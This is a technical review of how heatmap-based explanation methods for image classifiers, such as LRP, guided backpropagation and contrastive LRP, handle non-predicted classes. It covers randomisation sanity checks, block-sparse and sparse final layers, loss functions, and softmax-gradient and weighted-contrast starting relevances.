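The mixed scheme did not prevent global convergence in ResNet-50, even though the network has only one dense layer. Before that layer, ResNet-50 averages each channel over the whole grid, and in the backward pass the averaging step gives every position the same gradient. The grid of its last convolutional layers measures only 7 × 7, and relevance from the central position reaches all 49 positions after three 3 × 3 convolutions, so these layers behave almost like dense ones.

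### Randomising the network's weights

Switching from zebra to elephant replaces one set of weights in the last layer with another, so a heatmap that stays the same whatever those weights are cannot respond to the class. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether heatmaps depend on a network's learned weights. They replaced the weights with random ones, from the top layer down, and compared each new heatmap with the original. A method that explains what the network has learned should give a very different heatmap once the learned weights are gone.

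The gradient and Grad-CAM passed, but guided backpropagation failed, and its heatmaps resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no network. Sixt and colleagues later found a bug in the original code that had kept these heatmaps identical even when the early layers were random. In their runs, the heatmaps still stayed identical when only the last layer was random.

The gradient-times-input map for a photograph of a bird still showed the bird's outline after Adebayo and colleagues had randomised several blocks of layers, but the correlation between the signed values of the original and randomised maps fell to about zero almost immediately. LRP-0 equals gradient times input in a ReLU network, so a map that shows only absolute values could make LRP-0 look much less sensitive to randomisation than it is.

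When Sixt and colleagues ran the test on VGG-16 with more methods, the ones that returned the same heatmap for every class also failed it. Their heatmaps' structural similarity to the originals stayed close to 1 even after some convolutional layers were randomized. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found a similar division. All the methods that leave the gradient unmodified were sensitive to the random weights, and so was DeepLIFT.

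*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the choice of task can distort the result of the test. Its experiments use images that contain several objects, such as a digit and a shape, with one model trained to name the digit and another to name the shape. Guided backpropagation passed the test on these tasks because its heatmaps highlighted the object that determined the label and differed visibly from those of a random model. But a model trained only on digits may discard the shape in its early layers, so comparing separate models does not show that guided backpropagation can distinguish two classes within one model.

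The most detailed reply, *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022), came from a group that includes several of LRP's original developers. They found that guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did badly in the randomisation test but clearly beat the gradient in occlusion tests. For the occlusion tests, they replaced the highest-ranked regions of 1,000 ImageNet pictures with blurred copies and measured how far the prediction fell. They give two reasons for the discrepancy.

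The randomisation test, like the random-class test, gives noise a good score because the structural similarity of unrelated noise is close to zero.

The other is that randomising the upper layers leaves much of the network's behaviour intact. If the lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, no classifier placed on top of them can use it, and a faithful heatmap should leave the lake blank both before and after randomisation. Networks with skip connections, which carry activations past a layer unchanged, preserve even more of their behaviour. Randomising one convolution near the top of ResNet-34 left the 1,000 class scores strongly correlated with their old values, so a faithful explanation should hardly have changed.

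Large activations also tend to remain influential when the weights are random. A theorem by Binder and colleagues compares two equally large groups of neurons, one with activations at least five times as high as the other's. It shows that if the stronger group's total contribution to a neuron is positive, the probability that the weaker group's contribution exceeds it is at most about 6%.

Binder and colleagues accept that an explanation should change when the model changes, but they reject ranking explanation methods by how much the explanation changes. In their preprint, they call the test inadequate for this purpose. In the abstract of the version published in 2023, they warn more mildly against overinterpreting the test.

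These objections give much more reason to doubt a passed test than a failed one. Noise can make LRP-0 look sensitive to the weights and can keep random relevance vectors from aligning, so neither result proves that LRP-0 describes the classes well. But noise cannot make two heatmaps agree almost perfectly. Skip connections and large activations explain why some similarity should survive randomisation, but they do not justify identical heatmaps for zebra and elephant, because there the network is unchanged and computes a different score for each class.

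The good occlusion results do not excuse them either, since most ImageNet pictures show only one main object.

In their 2025 work on value bounds, Binder and colleagues add that LRP reacts so little to random weights partly because the limits on its relevances do not depend on the size of the weights. This explanation seems insufficient, because under the z+ rule the limits only require the relevances to lie between 0 and 1, and two completely different heatmaps could both do that.

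*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024) tries to repair the test. One version reduces noise by averaging the explanations of many slightly altered copies of the image. Another replaces similarity scores with a measure of how much the heatmap's entropy, or complexity, rises when the weights are randomised. As the paper describes it, this version randomises the whole model at once, so it cannot show whether a heatmap depends on the last layer, which is what matters for a change of class.

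### Heatmaps that resemble the input

The rank-1 theorem does not cover guided backpropagation, which fails in a similar way without multiplying non-negative matrices. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (Zheng, Sang and Xu, 2025) proposes one explanation for both failures. It groups guided backpropagation, the z+ rule and DTD under the name "negative filtering rule". Such a rule drops some terms from the ordinary gradient calculation so that the result points more toward the layer's activations.

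A ReLU neuron without a bias is active only if its weight vector is within 90 degrees of the input. The gradient adds up the weight vectors of the active neurons, some with a positive sign and some with a negative one. If a rule keeps only the vectors with a positive sign, they all lie on the input's side, so their sum points roughly towards the input. Zheng and colleagues prove that, in a network with one hidden layer and random weights that favour no direction, the result approaches the input itself as the number of neurons grows.

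For deeper networks, they prove that relevance proportional to a layer's activations leads to a closer match with the input than random relevance does. The match should therefore improve with every layer that uses such a rule. The proof assumes orthogonal weight vectors of equal length. Wide random layers nearly satisfy this assumption, but the trained layers of VGG-16 clearly violate it. In experiments on VGG-16, the heatmaps became more similar to the input as more layers used a filtering rule, though less so with trained weights than with random ones. With trained weights, colours and background disappeared and the object's edges remained.

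This account largely complements the rank-1 theorem. The theorem implies that all classes end up with the same direction $u$ under the z+ rule, and alignment suggests what $u$ looks like. The ReLU masks matter too, since they determine which weight vectors enter the sum. Gu and colleagues were therefore partly right about the masks, which help explain why the heatmap shared by all classes shows a recognisable object.

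Zheng and colleagues nevertheless present two experiments as evidence against the earlier explanations. In one, they removed most of the weights in the upper layers instead of randomising them. In a dense layer, for example, they kept only 0.25% of the input neurons. The heatmaps lost much of their content, whereas random weights had left them nearly unchanged. They argue that the rank-1 theorem predicts no change in either case. But the theorem excludes zero and orthogonal columns, which could easily arise when nearly all the weights are removed. Sixt and colleagues also expected only slow global convergence in the convolutional layers of VGG-16, so its upper layers could still influence which regions receive relevance.

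The other experiment is more convincing. Binder and colleagues had attributed the stability of the heatmaps partly to large activations, so Zheng and colleagues started the backward pass from only the top 10% of a layer's activations, and then from only the bottom 10% of its positive activations. The two heatmaps differed when the pass started in the lower layers, but were practically the same when it started in the upper layers. Large activations are therefore not necessary for this stability. For the z+ rule, the rank-1 theorem also gives reason to expect this result, because the starting point matters less the more layers lie below it.

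Zheng and colleagues conclude that these heatmaps show which information from the input the network used, rather than scoring the pixels. Such heatmaps may be useful for finding out what a network discards before its prediction. But this conclusion changes what a heatmap means for a class that the network did not predict. A heatmap labelled "elephant" would show what the active neurons have retained of the whole photograph, including the zebra as much as the elephant.

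## Regularising the dense layers to keep each class's evidence apart

If the dense layers blend the evidence for a zebra and an elephant, one remedy is to change the network before explaining it. Rieger and colleagues suspected that all classes draw on one large shared component, so they reserved some neurons in the dense layers for each class and blocked or discouraged connections between neurons of different classes. They did not change the rules of DTD.

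### Reserving neurons for each class

Their network for CIFAR-10 had four convolutional layers, followed by dense layers of 1,024, 512 and 10 neurons. Let $C(i)$ be the class that owns neuron $i$. The strict version of the method, hard block-sparsity, minimises the usual training loss $J$ but allows no weights between classes:

$$\min_{w,b} J(f) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w_{ij}^{(l)} = 0 \ \text{ if } \ C(i) \neq C(j)$$

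Here the weight $w_{ij}^{(l)}$ connects neuron $i$ to neuron $j$ in dense layer $l$. In practice, one can multiply the weights by a mask of zeros and ones after every training step, or split the top of the network into separate pathways that meet only near the convolutional layers.

Relevance that starts at the elephant output can then reach only elephant neurons until it leaves the dense layers. The columns for different classes in the z+ rule's matrices become orthogonal, which is one of the cases that the rank-1 theorem excludes.

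Soft block-sparsity allows connections between classes but makes them costly:

$$\min_{w,b} J(f) + \lambda \sum_{l,i,j} \big|w_{ij}^{(l)}\big| \cdot \mathbf{1}_{C(i) \neq C(j)}$$

The last factor is 1 for weights between classes and 0 for all others, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. This L1 penalty pushes small weights toward zero as strongly as large ones, so it tends to set weights to exactly zero unless they reduce the training loss enough to outweigh the added penalty.

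A variant called L1+ replaces $|w|$ with $\max(0, w)$, so it penalises only positive weights between classes. This suits DTD because the z+ rule ignores negative weights. If the penalty removes every positive weight between classes, the z+ rule keeps the classes as far apart as hard blocks would, but a zebra neuron can still lower the elephant score in the forward pass. Guided backpropagation also benefits. A zebra neuron with only negative weights to the elephant neurons would receive a negative signal, which guided backpropagation sets to zero. The ordinary gradient, however, passes through negative weights.

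Giving each class its own block of neurons doesn't necessarily send their relevance to different pixels. The zebra block and the elephant block might each contain a grass detector with the same weights from the convolutional layers. Relevance for the two classes would then pass through different neurons but continue in the same proportions to the same patch of grass. That is the right result if grass raises the network's scores for both animals.

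### Accuracy and separation on three datasets

Rieger and colleagues trained networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and FashionMNIST, which contains small greyscale images of clothing. They kept all biases at or below zero, as DTD requires, and trained without a penalty until the loss had not improved for eight epochs (passes through the training data). They then fine-tuned separate versions of this baseline with hard blocks, L1 and L1+, using the same stopping criterion. They chose λ = 1.0 by rule of thumb.

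| Dataset | Unrestricted | Hard blocks | L1 | L1+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.16% | 99.29% | 99.20% | 99.25% |
| FashionMNIST | 91.98% | 91.84% | 92.21% | 92.55% |
| CIFAR-10 | 83.02% | 71.75% | 84.20% | 84.07% |

Hard blocks lowered accuracy by 11 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and barely lowered it on the other two datasets. CIFAR-10 has classes such as cars and trucks, which can share wheel detectors, and with hard blocks the network has to build separate combinations of features for each class. The soft penalties avoided this drop in accuracy. Their small gain over the baseline may come from the additional training or from the usual benefits of regularisation.

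L1 regularisation raised the expected cosine distance, Rieger and colleagues' measure of separation, on all three datasets for DTD and guided backpropagation, and repeated runs with other network configurations gave the same result. It had no significant effect on sensitivity analysis. The team attributes this to sensitivity analysis following local changes in the network's function and depending less on how the network organises itself. Sensitivity analysis may also have had less room to improve, since noise in the gradient alone already raises the distance.

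For example, the two heatmaps for the picture of flared trousers were nearly the same before structuring. Afterwards, DTD and guided backpropagation highlighted the gap between the legs for "trousers". The "dress" heatmap spread more evenly over the garment and emphasised its flared outline. The heatmap for the correct class also improved, because it now concentrated on the feature that distinguishes trousers from a dress.

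### A recurrent network and a mosaic of three images

The same team also tested recurrent networks, which they expected to have the same problem. Each input was a mosaic of three images side by side, two from one class and one from another, and the network had to identify the class that appeared twice. It processed the mosaic from left to right in twelve strips, each seven pixels wide.

This design has a known correct answer, because relevance for the repeated class should fall on its two images. Rieger and colleagues added up the relevance on each image and computed the cosine similarity between the three totals and a vector such as (1, 0, 1), which marks the two matching images. Even a heatmap that gives all three images equal relevance scores 0.82, so the measure is less demanding than it looks.

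They compared five designs for the cell, the part of the network that updates the internal state after each strip. The "shallow" cell takes a weighted sum of the old state and the new strip. The other cells first pass the strip through more layers, and two use a version of LSTM, a design with gates that control what the state retains. All five had between 150,000 and 185,000 parameters.

With the shallow cell, DTD put most of the relevance on the rightmost pixels, which the network had read last. The LSTM cells gave much more balanced heatmaps and better scores for DTD, guided backpropagation and sensitivity analysis. The problem was hard to detect from prediction accuracy. On MNIST, the shallow cell reached 98.12% and the "deep" cell 98.16%, but their DTD scores differed widely.

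Unlike the cosine distance, this measure tests whether relevance is in the right place. But it concerns the class the network should predict, and the experiment compared architectures without any penalty between classes. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that structure affects explanations than that block-sparsity fixes the explanations of non-predicted classes.

The recurrent networks had another modification that matters for class scores. Rieger and colleagues gave softmax one additional input with a constant value of zero:

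$$P_c = \frac{\exp(S_c)}{1 + \sum_k \exp(S_k)}$$

An ordinary softmax can assign 95% to a class with a score of zero if the other scores are low enough. With the additional input, a score of zero yields at most 50%, and 95% requires a score of at least 2.9. The network therefore needs positive evidence for the class it predicts, not only evidence against the others. This helps DTD with the predicted class, but a non-predicted class may still get an empty heatmap.

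### Why the method does not scale to many classes

Rieger reported in the 2018 thesis that changing the network's structure worked for small numbers of classes, without large losses in performance or more demanding training. Rieger found no efficient structural change for large numbers of classes, but changing the propagation rules still produced sensible explanations.

Simple arithmetic suggests why. Divide a layer with $n$ inputs and $m$ outputs into $C$ equal blocks. Each block contains $\frac{n}{C} \cdot \frac{m}{C}$ weights, so all the blocks together contain $nm/C$. The share of weights that cross between classes is

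$$1 - \frac{1}{C}$$

The penalty applies to 90% of the weights with 10 classes and to 99.9% with ImageNet's 1,000. A layer of 512 neurons has about 51 per class with 10 classes, but fewer than one per class with 1,000. VGG-16 has two dense layers of 4,096 neurons each, or about four neurons per ImageNet class in each layer, so each class would keep about 16 weights between the two layers.

Wider layers would solve this, but giving each of 1,000 classes 51 neurons would take 51,000 neurons per layer. With a soft penalty, two such layers would have 2.6 billion weights connecting them during training. Hard blocks would need only 2.6 million, but each dog breed would then have to combine the convolutional features separately. Putting all the dog breeds in one block would avoid this, but the method would then no longer separate the breeds, and the runner-up class for a dog image is often another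 breed. The penalty is also a sum over weights, so a value of λ that works for a small layer may be far too strong for a large one.

Even with ten classes, the heatmaps explain the fine-tuned network, not the original. The two networks may rely on different features even if they are equally accurate, so the heatmaps may not show an engineer why an original model already in use confused two classes. The approach therefore makes most sense for people willing to deploy the fine-tuned network.

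The other limit is that the design produces separation in the dense layers whether or not the heatmap marks what the network used. For the convolutional networks, Rieger and colleagues measured how much the heatmaps differed but not whether they were correct. They could have tested this directly by covering the gap between the trouser legs and recording both class scores.

### Letting training assign the filters

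Later work made the assignment of neurons to classes more flexible. Liang, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Training Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks by Differentiating Class-specific Filters*, let training decide which filters of the last convolutional layer serve which classes. A filter here is one of the layer's feature detectors. Their gate matrix $G$ contains a number between 0 and 1 for every combination of class and filter. In some epochs, the network multiplies each filter's output by its gate for the image's true class, which silences the filters that belong to other classes. In the remaining epochs, it trains normally. The combined objective is

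$$\min_{\theta, G}\ \mathrm{CE}(y, \tilde{y}) + \lambda_1\, \mathrm{CE}(y, \tilde{y}^G) + \lambda_2\, d(\lVert G \rVert_1, g)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, CE is the cross-entropy loss (the usual loss for classifiers), $\tilde{y}$ is the normal prediction and $\tilde{y}^G$ is the prediction with gates. The last term penalises the sum of all gates once it exceeds a limit $g$. Each filter must keep at least one gate at 1, and similar classes may share a filter. The gates depend on the true label, so the network runs without them after training.

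Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 91.92%, compared with 91.69% after normal training. On ImageNet it fell from 69.76% to 67.84%, using a ResNet-18 with only 512 filters for the 1,000 classes. Since every filter needs one gate at 1, the average gate normally can't be lower than $1/C$, or 0.001. Training brought the average down to 0.0016. At that average, the gates add up to about 820, which is less than one fully open gate per class, so there are still too few neurons, as with fixed blocks.

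Liang and colleagues also tested whether the network depended on the assignment of filters to classes. When they removed the filters assigned mainly to airplanes in the CIFAR-10 network, it could no longer recognise airplanes. A normally trained network could still recognise airplanes after they removed the 10% of its filters that responded most strongly to them. This test measures how the network itself behaves, which the distance between two heatmaps cannot do.

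Heatmaps built from the filters' activations also located objects better for almost all of the six animal classes. But each test image was cropped around one labelled animal, so the result doesn't show whether the heatmaps for two animals in the same photograph would differ.

### Sparse final layers

Another approach is to leave the hidden layers alone and reduce the number of features that each class score uses. Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, replaced only the last layer of trained networks. They fitted the new layer with an elastic net, which adds to the loss a mixture of the absolute and squared sizes of the weights $\beta$:

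$$\lambda \left( \frac{1-\alpha}{2} \lVert \beta \rVert_2^2 + \alpha \lVert \beta \rVert_1 \right)$$

On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 needed only about 20 features per class instead of 2,048, and its accuracy fell from 74.03% to 72.24%. To see how widely each layer spreads its evidence, Wong and colleagues tested it using only each class's ten most heavily weighted features, and then using only the others.

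| Last layer | All features | Top ten only | All except the top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 74.03% | 58.46% | 55.22% |
| Sparse | 72.24% | 69.78% | 10.84% |

The dense layer still classified more than half the images correctly without its ten most important features, so an explanation limited to those features would omit much usable evidence.

People also understood the sparse layer better. Wong and colleagues showed participants visualisations of five features the network used for an unnamed class, then asked which of three images would score highest for that class. Participants chose correctly 63% of the time with the sparse layer and 36% with the dense one. Guessing would be correct 33% of the time.

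A sparse layer can also help explain why the model did not predict the correct class. In over 30% of the sparse model's errors on ImageNet, setting a single feature to zero corrected the prediction. For these images, the researchers showed people the strongest feature of the wrongly predicted class and that of the correct class, without naming either class. In about 60% of cases, people judged that the wrong class's feature matched the image better, so many of the mistakes had a cause that a person could see.

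Classes that each use only a few features can still share them, and some researchers consider sharing an advantage. Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues (2025), in *QPM*, argue that sparsity alone produces features that each detect a whole class, and explaining "Doberman" by a Doberman detector is uninformative. Their model therefore has fewer features than classes. Each class score is the unweighted sum of five features from a common pool of 50. An optimisation assigns features to classes, and the rest of the network then adapts to that assignment. Accuracy on ImageNet was 74.2%, compared with 76.1% for the dense network.

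This design is almost the opposite of block-sparsity. In one such model, "Rottweiler" and "Doberman" share four features, and each has a fifth of its own that responds to the head. Heatmaps for the two scores should therefore look much alike, because most of the support is the same, but the difference between the scores depends on only two features. The model also made an error that could be predicted from this structure, classifying a Doberman as a Rottweiler when its head was not visible.

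Its successor, *CHiQPM* (2025), applies a ReLU to the features, so no contribution to a class score can be negative. In such a layer, LRP-0 and the z+ rule give the same result, since the z+ rule has no negative evidence to discard. But stripes then cannot lower the elephant score. The layers below can still blend relevance as before.

In 2026, *DINO-QPM* adapted the method to a vision foundation model, a large general-purpose image network, and *MonoQPM* split the features into separate concepts. These models make the last step of a prediction easy to read, but that does not show that relevance will reach the right pixels.

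### The loss function of the last layer

The loss used to train the last layer can matter even more than its structure. Gairola, Böhle and colleagues (2025), in *How to Probe*, froze trained networks and added a new linear layer to each. They trained one version with the cross-entropy loss, which applies softmax to the scores, and another with binary cross-entropy. Binary cross-entropy treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question:

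$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_c \Big[ t_c \log \sigma(S_c) + (1 - t_c) \log\big(1 - \sigma(S_c)\big) \Big]$$

Here $t_c$ is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others, and $\sigma(S) = 1/(1+e^{-S})$ turns a class's score into a probability without using the other classes' scores.

Gairola and colleagues then explained each class in a grid of photographs and measured the share of positive relevance that fell on that class's photograph. The table gives the results for LRP on ResNet-50 networks that differ in how they learned their features.

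| Training of the frozen network | Cross-entropy | Binary cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| DINO (without labels) | 52% | 92% |
| MoCo v2 (without labels) | 50% | 80% |
| BYOL (without labels) | 48% | 66% |
| CLIP (images with captions) | 19% | 51% |
| Ordinary training with labels | 9% | 32% |

Accuracy hardly changed. For the network trained with labels, it was 75.5% with cross-entropy and 75.6% with binary cross-entropy. An even spread of relevance would score 25%, so that network's improvement is less impressive than it looks. With cross-entropy, most of the network's positive relevance must have fallen on photographs of the wrong classes.

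Gairola and colleagues suspect that the cause is that softmax gives the same probabilities when every score shifts by the same amount. Adding the same vector to every class's weights therefore changes no probability, but does change the contributions from which LRP starts. They built two last layers that always made identical predictions. The two layers' LRP heatmaps for "bighorn", a wild sheep, looked very different, and their localisation scores were 65.7% and 11.9%.

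The small network with activations (4, 1, 1) shows how this affects the separation between classes. Its first feature supports both classes equally. Adding the same number to that feature's weight for both classes leaves the softmax probabilities at 73% for A and 27% for B. If A is the true class, the ordinary loss stays at 0.31, but the other columns change.

| Added to the shared feature's weights | Scores of A and B | Loss with constant zero input | Binary cross-entropy | Similarity, LRP-0 | Similarity, z+ |
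|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 and 7 | 0.31 | 7.00 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| 0 | 4 and 3 | 0.33 | 3.07 | 0.45 | 0.87 |
| −0.5 | 2 and 1 | 0.41 | 1.44 | −0.19 | 0.63 |
| −0.875 | 0.5 and −0.5 | 0.68 | 0.95 | −0.87 | −0.11 |

Ordinary cross-entropy does not favour any of these rows over the others, so the size of the shared component in the last layer is partly arbitrary. Binary cross-entropy favours a small shared component, because a high score for an absent class raises the loss. The constant zero input that Rieger and colleagues added to softmax also makes the loss depend on the shared component, but favours a larger one. This added input ensures positive evidence for the predicted class without encouraging evidence specific to that class.

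Binary cross-entropy pushes the scores of non-predicted classes below zero, as in the last row, and the z+ rule then gives negative relevance to the features that support class B. The grid test partly avoids this problem because all the classes it explains are present in the image.

The benefit also depends on the explanation method and on the layers above the frozen network. For networks trained without labels, gradient times input and Grad-CAM did not improve consistently. When Gairola and colleagues replaced the linear layer with two or three ordinary dense layers, accuracy rose but localisation on ImageNet fell, which fits the view that dense layers blend evidence. When they used B-cos layers instead, localisation mostly improved. These layers produce a large output only if the input points in nearly the same direction as the weights.

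*Explanation-Aware Learning for Enhanced Interpretability in Biomedical Imaging* (2026) confirms that accuracy is a poor guide to these effects. It compares several ways of adding a term for explanation quality to the training loss. The choice made little difference to accuracy but changed the explanations considerably, and losses that contrast class scores offered a good balance between accuracy and explanation quality.

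Explanations that improve on other measures can still become less specific to a class. Arrighi, Belloni and colleagues (2026), in *On the Properties of Feature Attribution for Supervised Contrastive Learning*, compared cross-entropy with a contrastive loss, which pulls images of the same class together in the network's representation and pushes other images away. On a 50-class subset of ImageNet, the contrastive loss made Grad-CAM heatmaps more compact and improved their score in a test that removes the most important pixels first. But the structural similarity between the heatmaps for the predicted class and a random class rose from 0.20 to 0.34. Accuracy also fell from 89.17% to 85.85%, so the networks differed in more than their explanations. Arrighi and colleagues add that the pixel-test score may have improved partly because the network is more robust to damaged images, so the heatmaps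 are not necessarily more faithful.

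## Starting from a contrast between classes

Restructuring a network does not help explain one that is already in use. A remedy that takes less work changes only the starting relevance, not the network or the propagation rules. The elephant output still gets positive relevance, but something that stands for "not elephant" gets negative relevance, so that whatever the two have in common should cancel as relevance propagates back towards the input.

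Starting LRP from a contrast between classes takes only one backward pass. Below the last layer, LRP divides relevance in the same proportions for every class, so the heatmap depends linearly on the starting relevance. Starting with 9 on elephant and −9 on zebra therefore gives the same result as making a heatmap for each class with a starting relevance of 9, then subtracting the zebra heatmap from the elephant heatmap.

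### Two ways to build "not elephant"

Zhang and colleagues introduced the idea in 2016 as contrastive excitation backprop. Excitation backprop itself is the z+ rule, with the relevances read as probabilities. For the contrast, they add an imaginary output neuron for "non-elephant", whose weights are the elephant weights with all signs reversed, and subtract its relevance in the layer below the output. For target class $c$, neuron $j$ in that layer gets

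$$R_j = \left( \frac{z_{jc}^+}{\sum_{j'} z_{j'c}^+} - \frac{z_{jc}^-}{\sum_{j'} z_{j'c}^-} \right) R_c$$

The method then propagates the difference down under the z+ rule and sets any negative values in the final map to zero. Apart from biases, the formula is LRP-αβ with α and β both equal to 1, in the last layer only, so the relevances add up to zero instead of to the class score. The formula uses no other class's weights. It compares the evidence for elephant with the evidence against it, so the zebra matters only to the extent that its stripes count against elephant.

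Gu and colleagues carried the idea over to LRP in 2018. They had noticed that pixels on conspicuous edges get high relevance for every class, while the pixels specific to a class get more relevance in its own heatmap than in the others. One version of their contrastive LRP uses the same reversed weights. The other takes the target's score and spreads it, with a negative sign, evenly over all the other classes. Iwana, Kuroki and Uchida (2019), in *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, write this as a starting relevance, where $C$ is the number of classes:

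$$R_k = \begin{cases} S_c & \text{if } k = c \\ -\dfrac{S_c}{C-1} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Both versions also keep only the positive values of the final heatmap.

### Weighting each rival by its probability

With 1,000 classes and an elephant score of 9, the even spread gives zebra −0.009, the same as every class that is not in the picture. Iwana and colleagues object that this penalty is arbitrary. They construct a small network in which equal penalties from two other classes cancel the relevance of the neuron that the target depends on most.

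Their own method, softmax-gradient LRP, starts from the derivative of the target's probability with respect to each class score. The derivation is short. Taking the logarithm of the softmax formula gives

$$\log P_c = S_c - \log \sum_k \exp(S_k)$$

Raising $S_n$ by a small amount changes the last term by $P_n$ times that amount, and changes the first term only if $n$ is the target. Since the derivative of $P_c$ is $P_c$ times the derivative of its logarithm,

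$$R_n = \frac{\partial P_c}{\partial S_n} = \begin{cases} P_c\,(1 - P_c) & \text{if } n = c \\ -P_c\,P_n & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Each rival class receives a penalty, a negative starting relevance proportional to its probability, and the penalties add up in magnitude to the target's positive relevance. Suppose the network gives three classes probabilities of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02, and the second is the target. The starting relevances are −0.0720, +0.0736 and −0.0016, so the predicted class receives 98% of the penalty, whereas an even split would give it half. If the predicted class is the target, the values are +0.090, −0.072 and −0.018, and most of the penalty falls on the runner-up.

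The two-class network with activations (4, 1, 1) and scores of 4 and 3 shows how much of the shared feature each start removes. The table gives the results of applying the z+ rule to the last layer, with class B as the target.

| Start | Relevance of the three neurons | Shared feature's part of the positive relevance |
|---|---|---|
| Class score | (2.4, 0, 0.6) | 80% |
| Contrastive LRP, reversed weights | (2.4, −3, 0.6) | 80% |
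| Contrastive LRP, other classes | (0.4, −1, 0.6) | 40% |
| Softmax gradient | (0.026, −0.066, 0.039) | 40% |

Reversing the weights doesn't cancel the shared feature's relevance in this layer, because a neuron that supports a class contributes nothing to the class's reversed copy. Any cancellation can only happen in lower layers, where relevance for and against the class passes through the same neurons. The two versions used by Gu and colleagues are different calculations, although Gu and colleagues took their similar accuracy on VGG16 as a sign that they are equivalent.

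The last two rows differ only in scale because there is only one rival. Both put 40% on a feature that does not affect which class wins, because the z+ rule gives that feature 80% of B's relevance but only 67% of A's, and the subtraction does not remove this difference.

### What the tests found

Contrast helps a heatmap point at the right object. Zhang and colleagues tested this with their pointing game on COCO photographs in which the target covered less than a quarter of the image and at least one other class was present. With GoogLeNet, contrast raised accuracy from 37.1% to 48.3%, while pointing at the centre of the image scored 19.4%. However, they had retrained the output layer to give several labels at once, so most targets were classes the network was supposed to recognise rather than reject.

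However, when the task was to draw a box around the main object in an ImageNet picture, starting from a contrast between classes raised the error rate from 38.7% to 57.0%, because the heatmap shrank to the object's most distinctive part.

Reversing the weights also helps only methods that treat positive and negative signals differently. With the plain gradient, it changes only the sign, so the two maps of absolute values are identical and their difference is zero everywhere.

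Gu and colleagues found that both versions of contrastive LRP separated zebras from elephants on VGG16, even in photographs with a herd of each. The results were less impressive on their patch test, which measures how much the true class's score falls.

| Patch chosen by | AlexNet | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.162 | 0.371 |
| Contrastive LRP, other classes | 0.209 | 0.384 |
| Contrastive LRP, reversed weights | 0.203 | 0.391 |
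| Guided backpropagation | 0.184 | 0.448 |

The best contrastive version improved on LRP by 29% on AlexNet but by only 5% on VGG16, where guided backpropagation still did much better. The test uses only the true class, so neither VGG16 result is strong evidence about the contrastive method. The heatmaps for eight neurons in the toyshop picture, which were indistinguishable under plain LRP, are more informative. With reversed weights, they peaked on different toys, such as the lion, the gorilla and the panda, although two neurons still shared a heatmap that marked a tiger. The team used these peaks to choose the patches for its covering experiment.

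Iwana and colleagues ran the test closest to the question of non-predicted classes. They repeated the patch test on VGG16 with the second most probable class as the target, recorded its probability, and varied the patch from 1 to 9 pixels across. Covering the peak of the softmax-gradient LRP heatmap lowered the probability most at every patch size. Contrastive LRP came next, ahead of Guided Grad-CAM, which combines Grad-CAM with guided backpropagation. Covering the peak of the plain LRP heatmap raised the target's probability, as did covering a random patch. The plain heatmap's peak must often have been on evidence for the predicted class, and contrasting the classes moved the peak away from it.

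This is good evidence for contrast, but the test favors methods that find distinctive evidence, as softmax-gradient LRP is designed to do. The runner-up's probability falls most when the patch covers something that supports the runner-up but not the predicted class. Covering strong evidence that both classes share might barely change that probability. Recording the runner-up's class score as well would have shown whether the patch also covered the strongest support for that class.

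With the true class as the target, softmax-gradient LRP again beat the other LRP methods, although Guided Grad-CAM did slightly better with patches of 5 pixels or more. Results were similar in the pointing game, where Guided Grad-CAM was more accurate when Iwana and colleagues counted only the strongest pixels. Softmax-gradient LRP overtook it once they counted at least 67% of the pixels with positive relevance, so softmax-gradient LRP had put less relevance on the background.

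The method did poorly when the target filled the picture or was a minor part of it, as with a dish labelled "chocolate sauce", where the penalties from other classes overwhelmed the target. A picture labelled "spider web" counts among its successes because the heatmap left out nearly all of the spider. But a network may well use spiders to recognise webs. If it does, the spider supports both classes, and the heatmap correctly shows what distinguishes the web from the spider but omits some of the evidence for the web.

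### Explaining the probability instead of the score

Wang and Wang (2022), in *Why Not Other Classes?*, turned the softmax weighting into a general recipe for backpropagation methods. Let $\phi^t$ be the ordinary heatmap for target class $t$. Their weighted contrast is

$$\phi^t_{\text{weighted}} = \phi^t - \sum_{s \neq t} \alpha_s\, \phi^s, \qquad \alpha_s = \frac{\exp(S_s)}{\sum_{k \neq t} \exp(S_k)} = \frac{P_s}{1 - P_t}$$

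Setting every $\alpha_s$ to $1/(C-1)$ gives mean contrast, and putting all the weight on the highest-scoring rival gives max contrast. Dividing the softmax gradient by $P_t(1-P_t)$ leaves 1 for the target and $-\alpha_s$ for each rival. For gradient-based methods, explaining the weighted contrast is therefore the same as explaining the target's probability, up to a constant factor.

The weighted contrast differs from softmax-gradient LRP, which Wang and Wang consider insufficiently justified. An LRP heatmap $\phi^s$ distributes the score $S_s$, so the weighted contrast starts from $S_t$ on the target and $-\alpha_s S_s$ on each rival. Softmax-gradient LRP omits the scores. In the two-class network, the weighted contrast for B starts from 3 and −4, and LRP-0 then returns (0, −4, 3), correctly assigning no relevance to the shared feature. Starting from the softmax gradient would leave some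 relevance there, even under LRP-0. The z+ rule discards signs, so even from the weighted contrast's start it returns (−0.27, −1.33, 0.6), where the shared feature has slightly negative relevance for B.

In *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025) repeated the main experiments with their own code. They corrected an equation and a reported constant that was too small by a factor of three. Their heatmaps had much larger negative areas than the published ones, but their numerical results agreed with the original paper's. Changing pixels in the direction of the weighted or max contrast raised the target's probability, while the original gradient and the mean contrast mainly raised its score.

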